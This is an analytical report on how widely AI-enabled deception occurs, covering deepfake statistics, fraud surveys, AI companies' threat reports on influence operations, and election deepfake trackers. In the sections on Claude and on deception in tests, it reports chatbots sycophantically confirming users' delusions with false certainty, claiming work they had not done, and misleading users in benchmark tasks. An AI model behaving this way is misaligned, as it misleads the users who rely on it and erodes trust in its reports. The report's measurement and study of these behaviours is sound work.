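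UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence*, a United Nations information page, cites a 2025 study across 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes. That number must be scaled up from a sample, because no survey interviews that many children. It is better evidence about victims than a count of videos, but even a small share of mistaken answers would change the estimate considerably.

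Biometric Update reports on a survey of adults by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. One in seven of those who said they had seen a deepfake had seen a sexual one, and 15% of this smaller group said it showed someone they knew. That means about 2% of those who said they had seen a deepfake had seen a sexual one of someone they knew. This cannot be converted into a number of victims, because many people may have seen the same image.

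### Where "8 million" and "900%" come from

In a December 2025 article in Fortune (2025), Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies synthetic media, wrote that the number of deepfakes online had reportedly risen from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 900%". The article credited both figures to the security company DeepStrike. Many articles about the growth of deepfakes repeat them.

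DeepStrike has since disowned the figures. In *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, a page on the company's website updated in November 2026, Khalil (2025) explains that earlier versions only repeated the 8 million estimate and that it came from the British government. The government first published it as a forecast. Its *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* refers to "a projected eight million" deepfakes that would be shared in 2025. Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* quoted the sentence early in 2025, before anyone could have counted that year's deepfakes.

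In February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* described 8 million deepfakes as "estimated to have been shared" in 2025, without explaining the estimate. A later UK government case study drops "estimated" and states that around 8 million "were shared". It is unclear where the government got the projection. VoxBooster, a website about voice software, attributes it to a 2024 report by DeepMedia, which sells deepfake detection, but this is weak evidence and no other source here confirms it.

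The two claims are also incompatible. If the number of deepfakes grew from 500,000 to 8 million in two years, it quadrupled each year on average, which is annual growth of 300%. Annual growth of 900% is a tenfold increase each year, which would have produced 50 million deepfakes in 2025.

The 900% figure probably comes from much older data. The World Economic Forum (2021) cited a start-up's estimate that the number of deepfake videos online had risen from 14,678 in 2019 to 145,277 by June 2020, an increase of 890%. The 2019 number matches a count by Deeptrace, a detection company, and Fortune (2019) reported that 96% of the videos Deeptrace found were pornographic. If this is the origin, growth in mainly pornographic videos before 2021 is being cited as evidence of a surge in fraud in 2025. However, nobody has documented how the earlier figure came to be used this way.

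Therefore, neither figure measures AI-enabled fraud. The 8 million is a projection of the number of files shared for any purpose, and the 900% probably comes from comparing two early counts of videos.

### What security companies can see

Some companies measure deepfakes in their own systems, and Khalil summarises figures from two of them. Entrust, which checks customers' identities for other businesses, found deepfakes in one in five biometric fraud attempts (such as attempts to defeat a face check) across more than a billion verifications. It also found that deepfaked selfies rose by 58% in 2025. Pindrop, which monitors calls to businesses, reported a 680% rise in deepfake activity in 2024 across more than 1.2 billion calls.

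Entrust's one in five is a share of biometric fraud attempts, not of all identity checks. If 1% of checks were biometric fraud attempts (an invented figure), one in five of those would be 0.2% of all checks. A percentage increase also leaves out the starting level. After a 680% rise, one deepfake in 100,000 calls would become about eight in 100,000, and one in 100 would become about eight in 100.

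A security company's data can show a trend among its customers if the customers, the detection method and the way of counting stay the same, but these often change. Suppose a company checks a million bank applicants and finds 100 deepfakes. The next year, the banks' results are the same, but the company gains a cryptocurrency exchange with another million applicants, 900 of whom use deepfakes. The company can truthfully report a tenfold increase in the deepfakes it detected, although its existing customers saw no change. Better detection would also raise the count, and one criminal who tries 50 times may be counted 50 times.

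The company's data also include attempts that it blocked, which have no victim, and omit deepfakes that passed the check. Successful fraud could therefore be rising or falling while blocked attempts increase.

Security companies benefit when the threat looks large. In *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, Colman, the head of the detection company Reality Defender, presented the British projection as a surge of 1,500% and added that 8 million seemed small compared with what his company had observed. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a projection that Shufti, which sells identity checks, based on the attempts it had recorded. Their figures may still be right, and these companies see attacks that nobody else can, but they choose which results to publish, and outsiders rarely have the data to check them. Khalil, whose company sells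 security testing, advises readers not to use percentages that lack a denominator, a period or a dataset.

### A floor and a ceiling

The FBI's count is the closest figure to a minimum for the United States in 2025. It includes any complaint that refers to AI, so some cases are wrongly labelled, but unreported cases and complaints that don't mention AI almost certainly outnumber these. The true number of victims is therefore very likely above 22,000, and the true loss above $893 million.

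The best upper limit on the number of adults who lost money to AI-enabled scams is the number who lost money to scams of any kind, which Gallup puts at about 15 million, based on a question that doesn't mention AI. Mistaken answers would make this figure too high, but would still leave it valid as an upper limit. People who never discovered that they had been deceived would make it too low, as would errors in the sample. The equivalent limit for losses is about $68 billion, or $114 billion at the top of Gallup's interval.

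Gallup's 12% suggests about 1.8 million victims, which is within those limits, but that could be too high or too low because it depends on victims recognising that AI was used. The Hiya and Gartner surveys don't narrow the range, because they count contacts and attempts, most of which may not have cost anyone money. Security companies' growth rates don't narrow it either, because they don't show how many cases there were to begin with.

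## AI companies' records of their own users

Most studies of AI-enabled deception start with content that someone has already posted, sent or received. A chatbot company can look earlier, at the requests users type before any content becomes public. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* describes a ChatGPT user who recorded plans to fake a Chinese dissident's death, with a false obituary and images of a gravestone. Rumours of the death later appeared on Chinese-language websites, with details that matched the chat. Someone who saw only the rumours would have had little reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

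Investigators at AI companies search user records for accounts that break the rules, ban them and publish case studies. The companies' researchers also draw random samples of conversations to estimate how often something happens, which can't be done from the case studies.

### Seven invented writers

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced that the company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Iranian operators invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles for small media outlets. They published almost 100 articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. The British outlet Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of them, under four of the invented names. Another invented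 author posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, which anyone can join and where staff do not review posts before publication.

According to the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda, the figure of almost 100 includes republished articles, so there may have been fewer different texts. Every article deceived readers about who wrote it, but the count does not show how many contained false claims. OpenAI could not identify who ran the operation, though it thought it looked like the work of a firm for hire.

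### How investigators build a case

Investigators match what an account asked for with what later appeared in public. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), about an earlier Iranian case, traced comments written with ChatGPT to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram, and traced articles to five websites. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites, and after OpenAI shared its findings, Meta confirmed the Instagram account's connection to Iran. A report corroborated in this way is strong evidence that an operation took place.

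Operators may also describe their work in the chats. The Russians in the October report used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. An operator who wrote his own reports and asked ChatGPT only for an occasional translation would be much less likely to be caught and included in a company's report.

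An operation can appear in these reports even if AI wrote little of what it published. A Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and much of the centre's material seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Earlier, in August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). OpenAI found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on that group's website were copied from elsewhere online, and that its own models had not generated the site's content (Security Affairs, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). Both cases belong in a count of deceivers who use ChatGPT, but a text detector run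 on the two websites might have found very little AI-written text.

### What the reports say about reach

Operators have reason to exaggerate to their superiors, and OpenAI found that the Russians took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI therefore checked their claims against public evidence. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet repeated the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by proposing to ban entry to people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found, because a political figure reacted publicly.

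Most cases reach far fewer people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posted AI-generated comments and images on X blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI traced the campaign to China and found no evidence of "meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said in 2024 that AI helps operators produce and translate more but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). The Iranian case is a partial exception, because Linvill thinks AI made the articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and those outlets then distributed them.

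These are judgements about how far a story travelled. They do not estimate how many people read it or believed it.

### Why a list of operations is not a rate

The reports don't give a total to compare the number of banned accounts with. Dividing that number by the number of all ChatGPT accounts would give only the share that OpenAI caught, and that share, like Meta's removal counts, can rise when detection improves. The number of reported cases also depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs and which cases it decides to write up.

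Some case studies cover the same operation. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the Iranian operation of that name had returned and was posting short comments on X about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics. A researcher who added up the case studies would count it twice.

### A random sample of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from its consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, leads the user to adopt value judgements that are not their own, or results in actions that conflict with their values.

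A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with negligible risk, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the results would exclude a scammer who asked for help with a fake invoice. The study covers what a chatbot may do to its own user, whereas the threat reports cover what users do to other people.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total, on a scale from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe reality distortion if the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. The rates below are shares of all conversations in the sample, and some are read from a chart published by Anthropic.

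| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret something may never return to the chat to say so, and people who still hold a false belief don't see anything to regret.

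The rates vary greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. If none of the severe reality distortion occurred in software conversations, excluding them would raise its rate from 0.076% to about 0.13%. A chatbot used mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude even if it behaved the same way.

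### How well people checked the classifier

One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for related factors such as emotional attachment. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a moderate case rated as severe still counts as within one level. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so such errors could noticeably inflate the count of severe cases.

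Fifty conversations are also too few to measure false positives, the errors that matter most for a rare event. The severe reality distortion rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of all those conversations as severe, its mistakes could account for the whole figure. A test of 50 could easily miss an error rate that low.

The first filter causes errors in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Its miss rate may have been different in the main sample, where it discarded about 93% of all conversations, compared with 78% in the test.

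Both tests used conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Rating a conversation shares its full text with Anthropic. Using these conversations respects privacy, but people are more likely to rate unusually good or bad ones. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

### How much of this is manipulation

Anthropic writes that the users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for these answers and usually accept them with little resistance. This is a good argument about value judgements and actions. Someone who asks whether their partner is behaving badly and gets a blunt opinion has not been deceived, though they may be relying too much on a chatbot.

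The argument is weaker for beliefs. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. They asked Claude for an assessment, with questions such as "am I crazy?", and it answered with false certainty, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". The most common mechanism was sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy. Outright fabrication was rare.

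Some of the evidence fits Carroll and colleagues' explanation that a system can learn to manipulate because its training rewards approval. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it also rated their conversations favourably, while those who regretted an action did not. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. But choosing the answers it scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common.

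The 0.076% could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of manipulation. It includes fabrications that may be simple errors. It leaves out moderate cases in which Claude gave biased information, as well as any persuasion too subtle for Opus to detect. Opus also belongs to the same family as the models it judged, so it may make some of the same factual mistakes and rate a false answer as accurate.

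### From 0.076% to 76,000 conversations a day

Sharma and colleagues convert their rate into an absolute number by assuming a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential.

Random sampling error adds an uncertainty of only about 4,000 either way, far less than the assumptions do. The researchers chose 100 million as a conservative round number for a large service, noting that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. The calculation also applies Claude's rate to a service that may have different models and users. If that service's true rate were half or twice Claude's, the result would be 38,000 or 152,000. The number of people affected would be lower than the number of conversations, because someone caught up in a delusion may return several times a day.

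### Deception in ordinary use and in tests

Companies have published much less about how often their models lie in ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba acknowledged "petty forms of deception" in ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025). He gave the example of a chatbot that says it has done a great job of building a website when it hasn't, but he didn't say how often such deception occurs.

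OpenAI has the means to estimate how often its models are used to deceive people. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used past conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, then compared the predictions with what happened. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for this work.

Laboratory tests produce far higher figures. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gave seven models 120 software engineering tasks, each in Chinese and English. Some tasks had conflicting requirements, and the models misled the user in 49.88% of responses to these. In the other tasks the user had an openly deceptive aim, and the models went along with it in 64.29% of responses. The rates differed widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 misled the user in 3.33% of responses and never went along with a deceptive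 aim, while the corresponding rates for GPT-5.5 were 2.5% and 44.17%.

The test uses situations chosen to encourage deception, and nobody knows what share of real requests resemble them. If one request in 1,000 did (an invented figure), a model that deceived users in half of those situations would do so in 0.05% of all requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on its own difficult test cases do not represent average use.

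### What a company cannot see

Each company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. In one case from *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a likely Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos. Adding up several companies' lists would not solve this, because the same operation could be counted more than once.

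There is no central record of how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. If bans push deceivers towards these models, the companies could count fewer cases while deception continues or grows.

A user's purpose is often unclear from a single request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows a golf-themed comment that a scam network used to approach people on Facebook. A request to write a friendly comment about golf would look harmless, and a classifier that flagged every such request would mostly flag honest users. Investigators can infer more from an account's whole history, but they have little reason to examine an account until something draws their attention to it.

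Outsiders can check only part of this work. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot, but independent researchers cannot rerun them on the original conversations. Companies also decide what to release, as Meta did with its election figure. OpenAI's June report described a campaign about data centres that targeted the AI industry. Related accounts had spread false claims about OpenAI itself, so the company had an interest in publicising the campaign. Anthropic's study was less flattering to Anthropic, which makes it harder to dismiss as public relations.

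### Privacy

Companies could measure deception better if they kept more conversations for longer, but many people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. The conversations in Anthropic's sample included suicidal thoughts, domestic abuse and medical fears. A larger archive would expose these users to more harm from a leak, a curious employee or a government demand for data, and people who knew their conversations were being kept might stop asking for help.

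Supporters of aggregate analysis argue that researchers can estimate how common a use is without reading anyone's messages. Anthropic's tool, Clio, uses a model to rate and summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and shows researchers only a description of each group. For its study, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve its models, removed names and account details, and reported only totals.

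This method is a good answer to the fear that staff will read private chats, but it has drawbacks. People who allow their chats to be used may differ from those who refuse. Sharma and colleagues found that Clio's descriptions were not always faithful to the conversations, and they could not follow a user from one chat to the next, even though delusions may develop over weeks. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, they had to study trends in chats that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Disempowerment potential rose in those chats between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different kinds of users were rating chats.

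Aggregate analysis also cannot replace the investigations behind threat reports, because to connect seven invented journalists to a group of ChatGPT accounts, someone has to look at what those accounts wrote.

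## Why the estimates differ so widely

Anthropic's researchers rated 0.076% of Claude conversations as having severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), a report by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), found AI incidents in 80% of the countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of countries.

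The table compares the main figures. Its third column gives the unit each figure counts. If the unit is "view", a post with a million views counts a million times.

| Figure | What was counted, out of what | Unit | Cases identified by | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | AI incidents added, no total | Incident | News reports and editors | May–July 2026 | AI Incident Database |
| Under 1% | AI content on politics and social topics, out of all fact-checked misinformation | Rating | Fact-checkers, then an undisclosed method | 2024 elections | Meta |
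| 5.86% | AI images, out of election posts with images | Post | Detector | April 2025 | Livernoche and colleagues |
| 0.12% | Politically harmful AI images, out of such posts on X | View | Detector, then a language model | April 2025 | Livernoche and colleagues |
| 24% | AI images or video, out of misleading TikTok posts on five subjects | View | Fact-checkers | October 2025 | Science Feedback |
| About 2% | AI advertisements, out of US political advertising | Dollar | Staff, news reports, disclaimers | January 2025–November 2026 | Wesleyan Media Project |
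| 51% | AI-written messages, out of detected spam | Email | Detector | April 2025 | Hao and colleagues |
| 2.2% | Complaints that mention AI, out of all online crime complaints | Complaint | The complaint's wording | 2025 | FBI |
| 12% | Scams said to involve AI, out of scams in a survey | Scam | Victims and their households | 2025 | Gallup |
| 25% | People who report an AI voice scam call, out of American adults | Person | Recipients | Year before the survey | Hiya |
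| 0.076% | Severe reality distortion potential, out of Claude conversations | Conversation | Another Claude model | December 2025 | Anthropic |
| 80% | Countries with an AI incident, out of 50 with elections | Country | News reports | 2024 | IPIE |

### Changing one choice at a time

The Canadian data show how much the estimate for one set of posts depends on what is counted. The detector flagged 7.9% of the image posts on X. Counting views instead of posts lowers the figure to 0.52%, a factor of 15. Counting only the images that the paper calls politically harmful lowers it again to 0.12%, a factor of about 4. Together, the two choices lower the estimate by a factor of about 66.

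How much each choice lowers the estimate depends on which is made first. Across the three platforms, about half of the flagged images were political and not benign. If the same was true on X, and all of that half counts as politically harmful, narrowing the definition first would lower the estimate from 7.9% to about 4%, a factor of 2. Switching to views would then lower it by a factor of 33. Narrowing the definition has a larger effect after the switch to views, because the harmful images had smaller audiences than the harmless ones.

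Removals probably don't explain the low share of views. When Livernoche and colleagues compared views six months after the election, 13.8% of the flagged posts and 13.0% of the others were no longer available.

Other choices can be isolated in the same way, using figures from earlier sections.

| What changes | From | To | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame: X to Bluesky | 7.9% | 2.2% | 3.6 |
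| Denominator: misleading TikTok posts to all assessed TikTok posts | 24% | 6% | 4 |
| Detection: correcting the Canadian result on X for known errors | 7.9% | 9.2% | 1.2 |
| Detection: the same model trained on Semi-Truths instead of OpenFake | 8% | 79% | 10 |
| Unit: employees to organisations of 1,000 people (invented data) | 0.1% | 63% | 630 |

Detection error can be a minor cause of disagreement or the main one. It was minor in Canada because the researchers chose a detector that made few mistakes on posts from the same election.

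The effect of the date is harder to isolate, because few researchers have applied one method to the same material in different years. The Wesleyan Media Project comes closest. In its data, spending on AI advertisements was probably over 3,000 times as high in the 2026 cycle as in 2024, but its staff searched harder for such advertisements the second time.

A publisher's interests don't change the calculation, but they can affect which result it puts first. Science Feedback led with its finding that 24% of misleading TikTok posts used AI, rather than that 6% of all assessed posts were both misleading and AI-generated. The larger number better supports its call for the European Commission to make platforms label AI content. Meta, which had reason to want a small number, reported political AI content as a share of misinformation on all subjects. Science Feedback's and Meta's figures may both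 be accurate.

### Meta's figure and the outside estimate for Facebook

Meta's "less than 1%" and Science Feedback's 7% are both estimates of AI content as a share of misinformation, and both cover Facebook, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Meta | Science Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Facebook alone |
| Places | European Parliament election and ten countries | France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain |
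| Period | 2024 election periods | October 2025 |
| AI content counted | Elections, politics and social topics | Five subjects, including health |
| Denominator | Misinformation on every subject | Misinformation on the five subjects |
| Choice of posts | Fact-checkers chose what to rate | Random sample, from larger accounts only |
| Unit | Rating, with copies treated in an unknown way | View |
| Form of AI content | Not specified | Images and video, not text |
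| Clearly labelled AI media | Not eligible for the "Altered" rating from May 2024 | Counted if misleading |
| Identification of AI | "Confirmed or suspected", method undisclosed | By eye |

The choice of subjects could account for much of the gap. Health made up about 60% of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and YouTube. If the same was true of Facebook and Instagram, leaving health out of the numerator would lower Facebook's 7% to 2.8% and Instagram's 2.6% to about 1%. An equal mix of the two services would give about 2%. Adding celebrity hoaxes and other subjects to the denominator would lower the result further. AI video was also less convincing in 2024 than in October 2025.

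The 7% is also imprecise. The sample had 2,000 Facebook posts, so the published percentages imply that at most about 21 of them contained AI-generated misinformation. With so few posts, random error alone means the true share could be from about 4% to 10%. Meta's figure could therefore be correct for 2024 and Science Feedback's for 2025, but the difference between them does not measure growth.

### Deceptive intent in 78 election deepfakes

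Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. An earlier version said that most of the AI use was not deceptive, but they corrected this to half. Leaving out four financial scams raises the non-deceptive share slightly, to 39 of 74.

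A case counted as deceptive if, for example, it showed a candidate saying something the candidate had never said. Parody, openly acknowledged campaign uses and chatbots' mistaken answers to voters counted as non-deceptive. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently aimed to improve the material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read out.

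A different definition would change how some of these cases are classified. A count based on effects would include a chatbot's wrong answer that misleads a voter, even though nobody intended it. In Indonesia, cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such avatars as a familiar kind of propaganda, not as false information. Someone who defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning might well count them as manipulation. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) sorts cases from two trackers into several practices rather than two categories, including informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming and defaming.

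The 50% also covers only cases that somebody noticed. A faked confession is more newsworthy than a translated speech, which probably raises the deceptive share. Deceptions that nobody recognised are left out, which lowers it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries. At least one entry was also wrong, a video that used a hired actor and no AI.

### Countries with at least one incident

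IPIE collected 215 incidents from 40 of the 50 countries. According to its announcement of the results (IPIE, 2025), the database draws on media around the world and covers all reported political uses of generative AI, not only deceptive ones. The sources described 69% of the incidents as harmful. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* nevertheless presents all 215 as "deepfake electoral disinformation".

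The 80% gives a country with one incident the same weight as a country with 50. It also rises as campaigns get longer or monitoring improves. If incidents occur independently and monitors record an average of λ per country, the chance that a country has at least one on record is

1 − e^(−λ).

With λ = 1.6, the result is 80%. If campaigns last twice as long, or monitors detect twice the share of incidents, λ doubles to 3.2 and the result rises to 96%. Further increases in λ push the result towards 100%, even if AI is no more common in a given week.

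The average was 4.3 incidents per country. If the incidents had been spread at random, about 99% of countries would have had at least one, so they were concentrated in some countries. The ten countries with no incidents on record may have had none, or they may have had incidents that nobody reported.

A stricter threshold gives a much lower figure. *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, reports that 39% of elections since autumn 2023 had a "significant deepfake campaign". According to its methodology page, the *Spitting Images* tracker leaves out AI-written text, relies mainly on English-language media and counts a whole campaign as one case. Each case needs international coverage or a fact-check, or a second source if only a local outlet reported it.

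Trackers can disagree even about a single election. GMF listed four deepfakes related to the British election of 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an Alan Turing Institute count of 16 viral cases in the same election, though that count also included other AI-enabled disinformation. A later Catalan study, summarised in Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*, uses another "at least one" measure, which would also rise with better monitoring.

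### The dispute over whether fears were overblown

Simon and Altay argue that predictions of AI-driven manipulation in the 2024 elections greatly overstated its influence. They first cite evidence that mass persuasion is difficult with any technology. A review they quote averaged the results of 40 field experiments on American general elections and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose. A fake must also get the attention of voters who already see more messages than they can follow. People who want false stories that suit their views had plenty before AI, so a larger supply would not necessarily increase consumption.

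The counts from 2024 support Simon and Altay. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts found AI in 1.35% of its 1,695 fact-checks, and an estimate for Bangladesh was 1.9%. The News Literacy Project found it in about 6% of the American election misinformation it had collected. These organisations worked separately from Meta, and AI fakes were a popular news story that year, so the obvious ones should have been more likely to be counted. Simon and Altay add that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have "left clearer traces", such as unexplained gaps between polls and results.

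Their argument is stronger about large effects on elections than about how common deception is. They accept that the evidence doesn't rule out subtler influence. They also repeat Meta's figure without mentioning that it covers only political and social topics.

The opposing view is that low figures partly reflect what researchers can't see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Indian parties use nested WhatsApp groups, which can carry a message from a state office to tens of millions of people within hours. Because the messages are encrypted, WhatsApp can't read them, so they can't be given fact-checking labels or recorded in advertising archives. GMF found that many of the deepfakes it tracked had first spread through WhatsApp groups rather than public posts, and it could list them only because they later attracted attention.

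Convincing fakes and fakes aimed at local targets are also easy to miss. The German Council on Foreign Relations points out that campaigns often have no incentive to reveal their use of AI. A fake about a village council is unlikely to attract international coverage, and the AI Incident Database recorded 14 political cases from Kosovo in three months once an editor looked for them. *Brave New Ballot*, published by IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities, argues that the early evidence from 2024 is no reason to become less vigilant.

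One study has tested the claim that a lot of AI content circulates unseen in private messages. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined more than 2,000 viral items from over 1,000 WhatsApp groups in rural India and found a "minimal presence" of AI content. Simon and Altay cite a related analysis in which fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages, or about 1%, contained AI content. This is evidence against the claim, but only for widely forwarded messages in one setting. The messages also date from 2023, when convincing AI video barely existed.

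*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers an explanation for the low counts that doesn't depend on hidden cases. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because deceptive attacks carry legal and reputational risks. Those risks matter less to an anonymous scammer or a foreign agency, so the explanation applies best to domestic campaigns.

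Each position could turn out to be wrong. If random samples, weighted by how often each item was viewed, found that AI deception made up a large share of what voters saw about an election, that would suggest the low counts from 2024 had missed much of it. Experiments showing that such material changed many votes would count against the argument about persuasion. Polls are a weaker test, because ordinary polling error could hide a shift of one percentage point.

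A low count can always be blamed on missed cases, so the view that much AI deception goes unseen needs a test it could fail. That view would be much less plausible if people in several countries donated their private messages, and investigators traced the sources of the images and recordings but still found AI deception in only about 1%. The same would be true if intensive searches for local cases found few new ones.

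The data from 2026 support the worried side's view of how common AI content is. Science Feedback's survey, published in March, found far more AI in misleading videos than the 2024 counts suggest, and the AI-generated misinformation in its sample had about 34 million views. However, most of this misinformation on TikTok and YouTube concerned health, so the survey provides little evidence about elections. There was also far more AI advertising in the US midterms than in 2024, though nobody has established how much of it was deceptive.

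The 2026 evidence has barely changed either side's view on whether AI changes election results, because the midterm results don't isolate the effect of AI advertisements. A lack of reported local cases would be weaker evidence that few occurred in 2026 than it was in 2024. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Hendrix for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that the federal government had withdrawn its support for sharing information about election threats. Press attention may have weakened too, since Simon and Altay found that the share of news stories mentioning AI, elections and threats together had begun to fall by May 2025.

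## What a better measurement system would need

No single method can show how common AI-enabled manipulation is, because each misses cases that another could find. A better system would combine random samples from platforms, human review focused where fakes are likely, tests with planted fakes, marks that record how a file was made, incident reports and a regular survey of victims. Most of these exist in some form, but nobody runs them as one system.

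### Random samples from platforms

Drawing a random sample of social media posts requires a complete list of them, which only the platforms have. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines, those that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026. ChatGPT counts as a search engine, so researchers may eventually be able to request data about a chatbot.

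*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes to platform data. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public posts and to a national regulator for non-public data. The regulator vets them and sends the platform a request on their behalf. The public route has existed since 2023, but the vetted one opened fully only in October 2025.

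To enforce the public route, the Commission has opened several proceedings and accepted commitments from AliExpress. It issued its first fine to X in December 2025, for €120 million, about €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and had three part-time employees to assess them. The Commission ruled that platforms may not charge for this access, require researchers to belong to an institution, or forbid eligible researchers to scrape public posts (collect them automatically from the website).

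In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X has six months to carry out the plan before an external audit, so nobody will know until 2027 whether access has improved.

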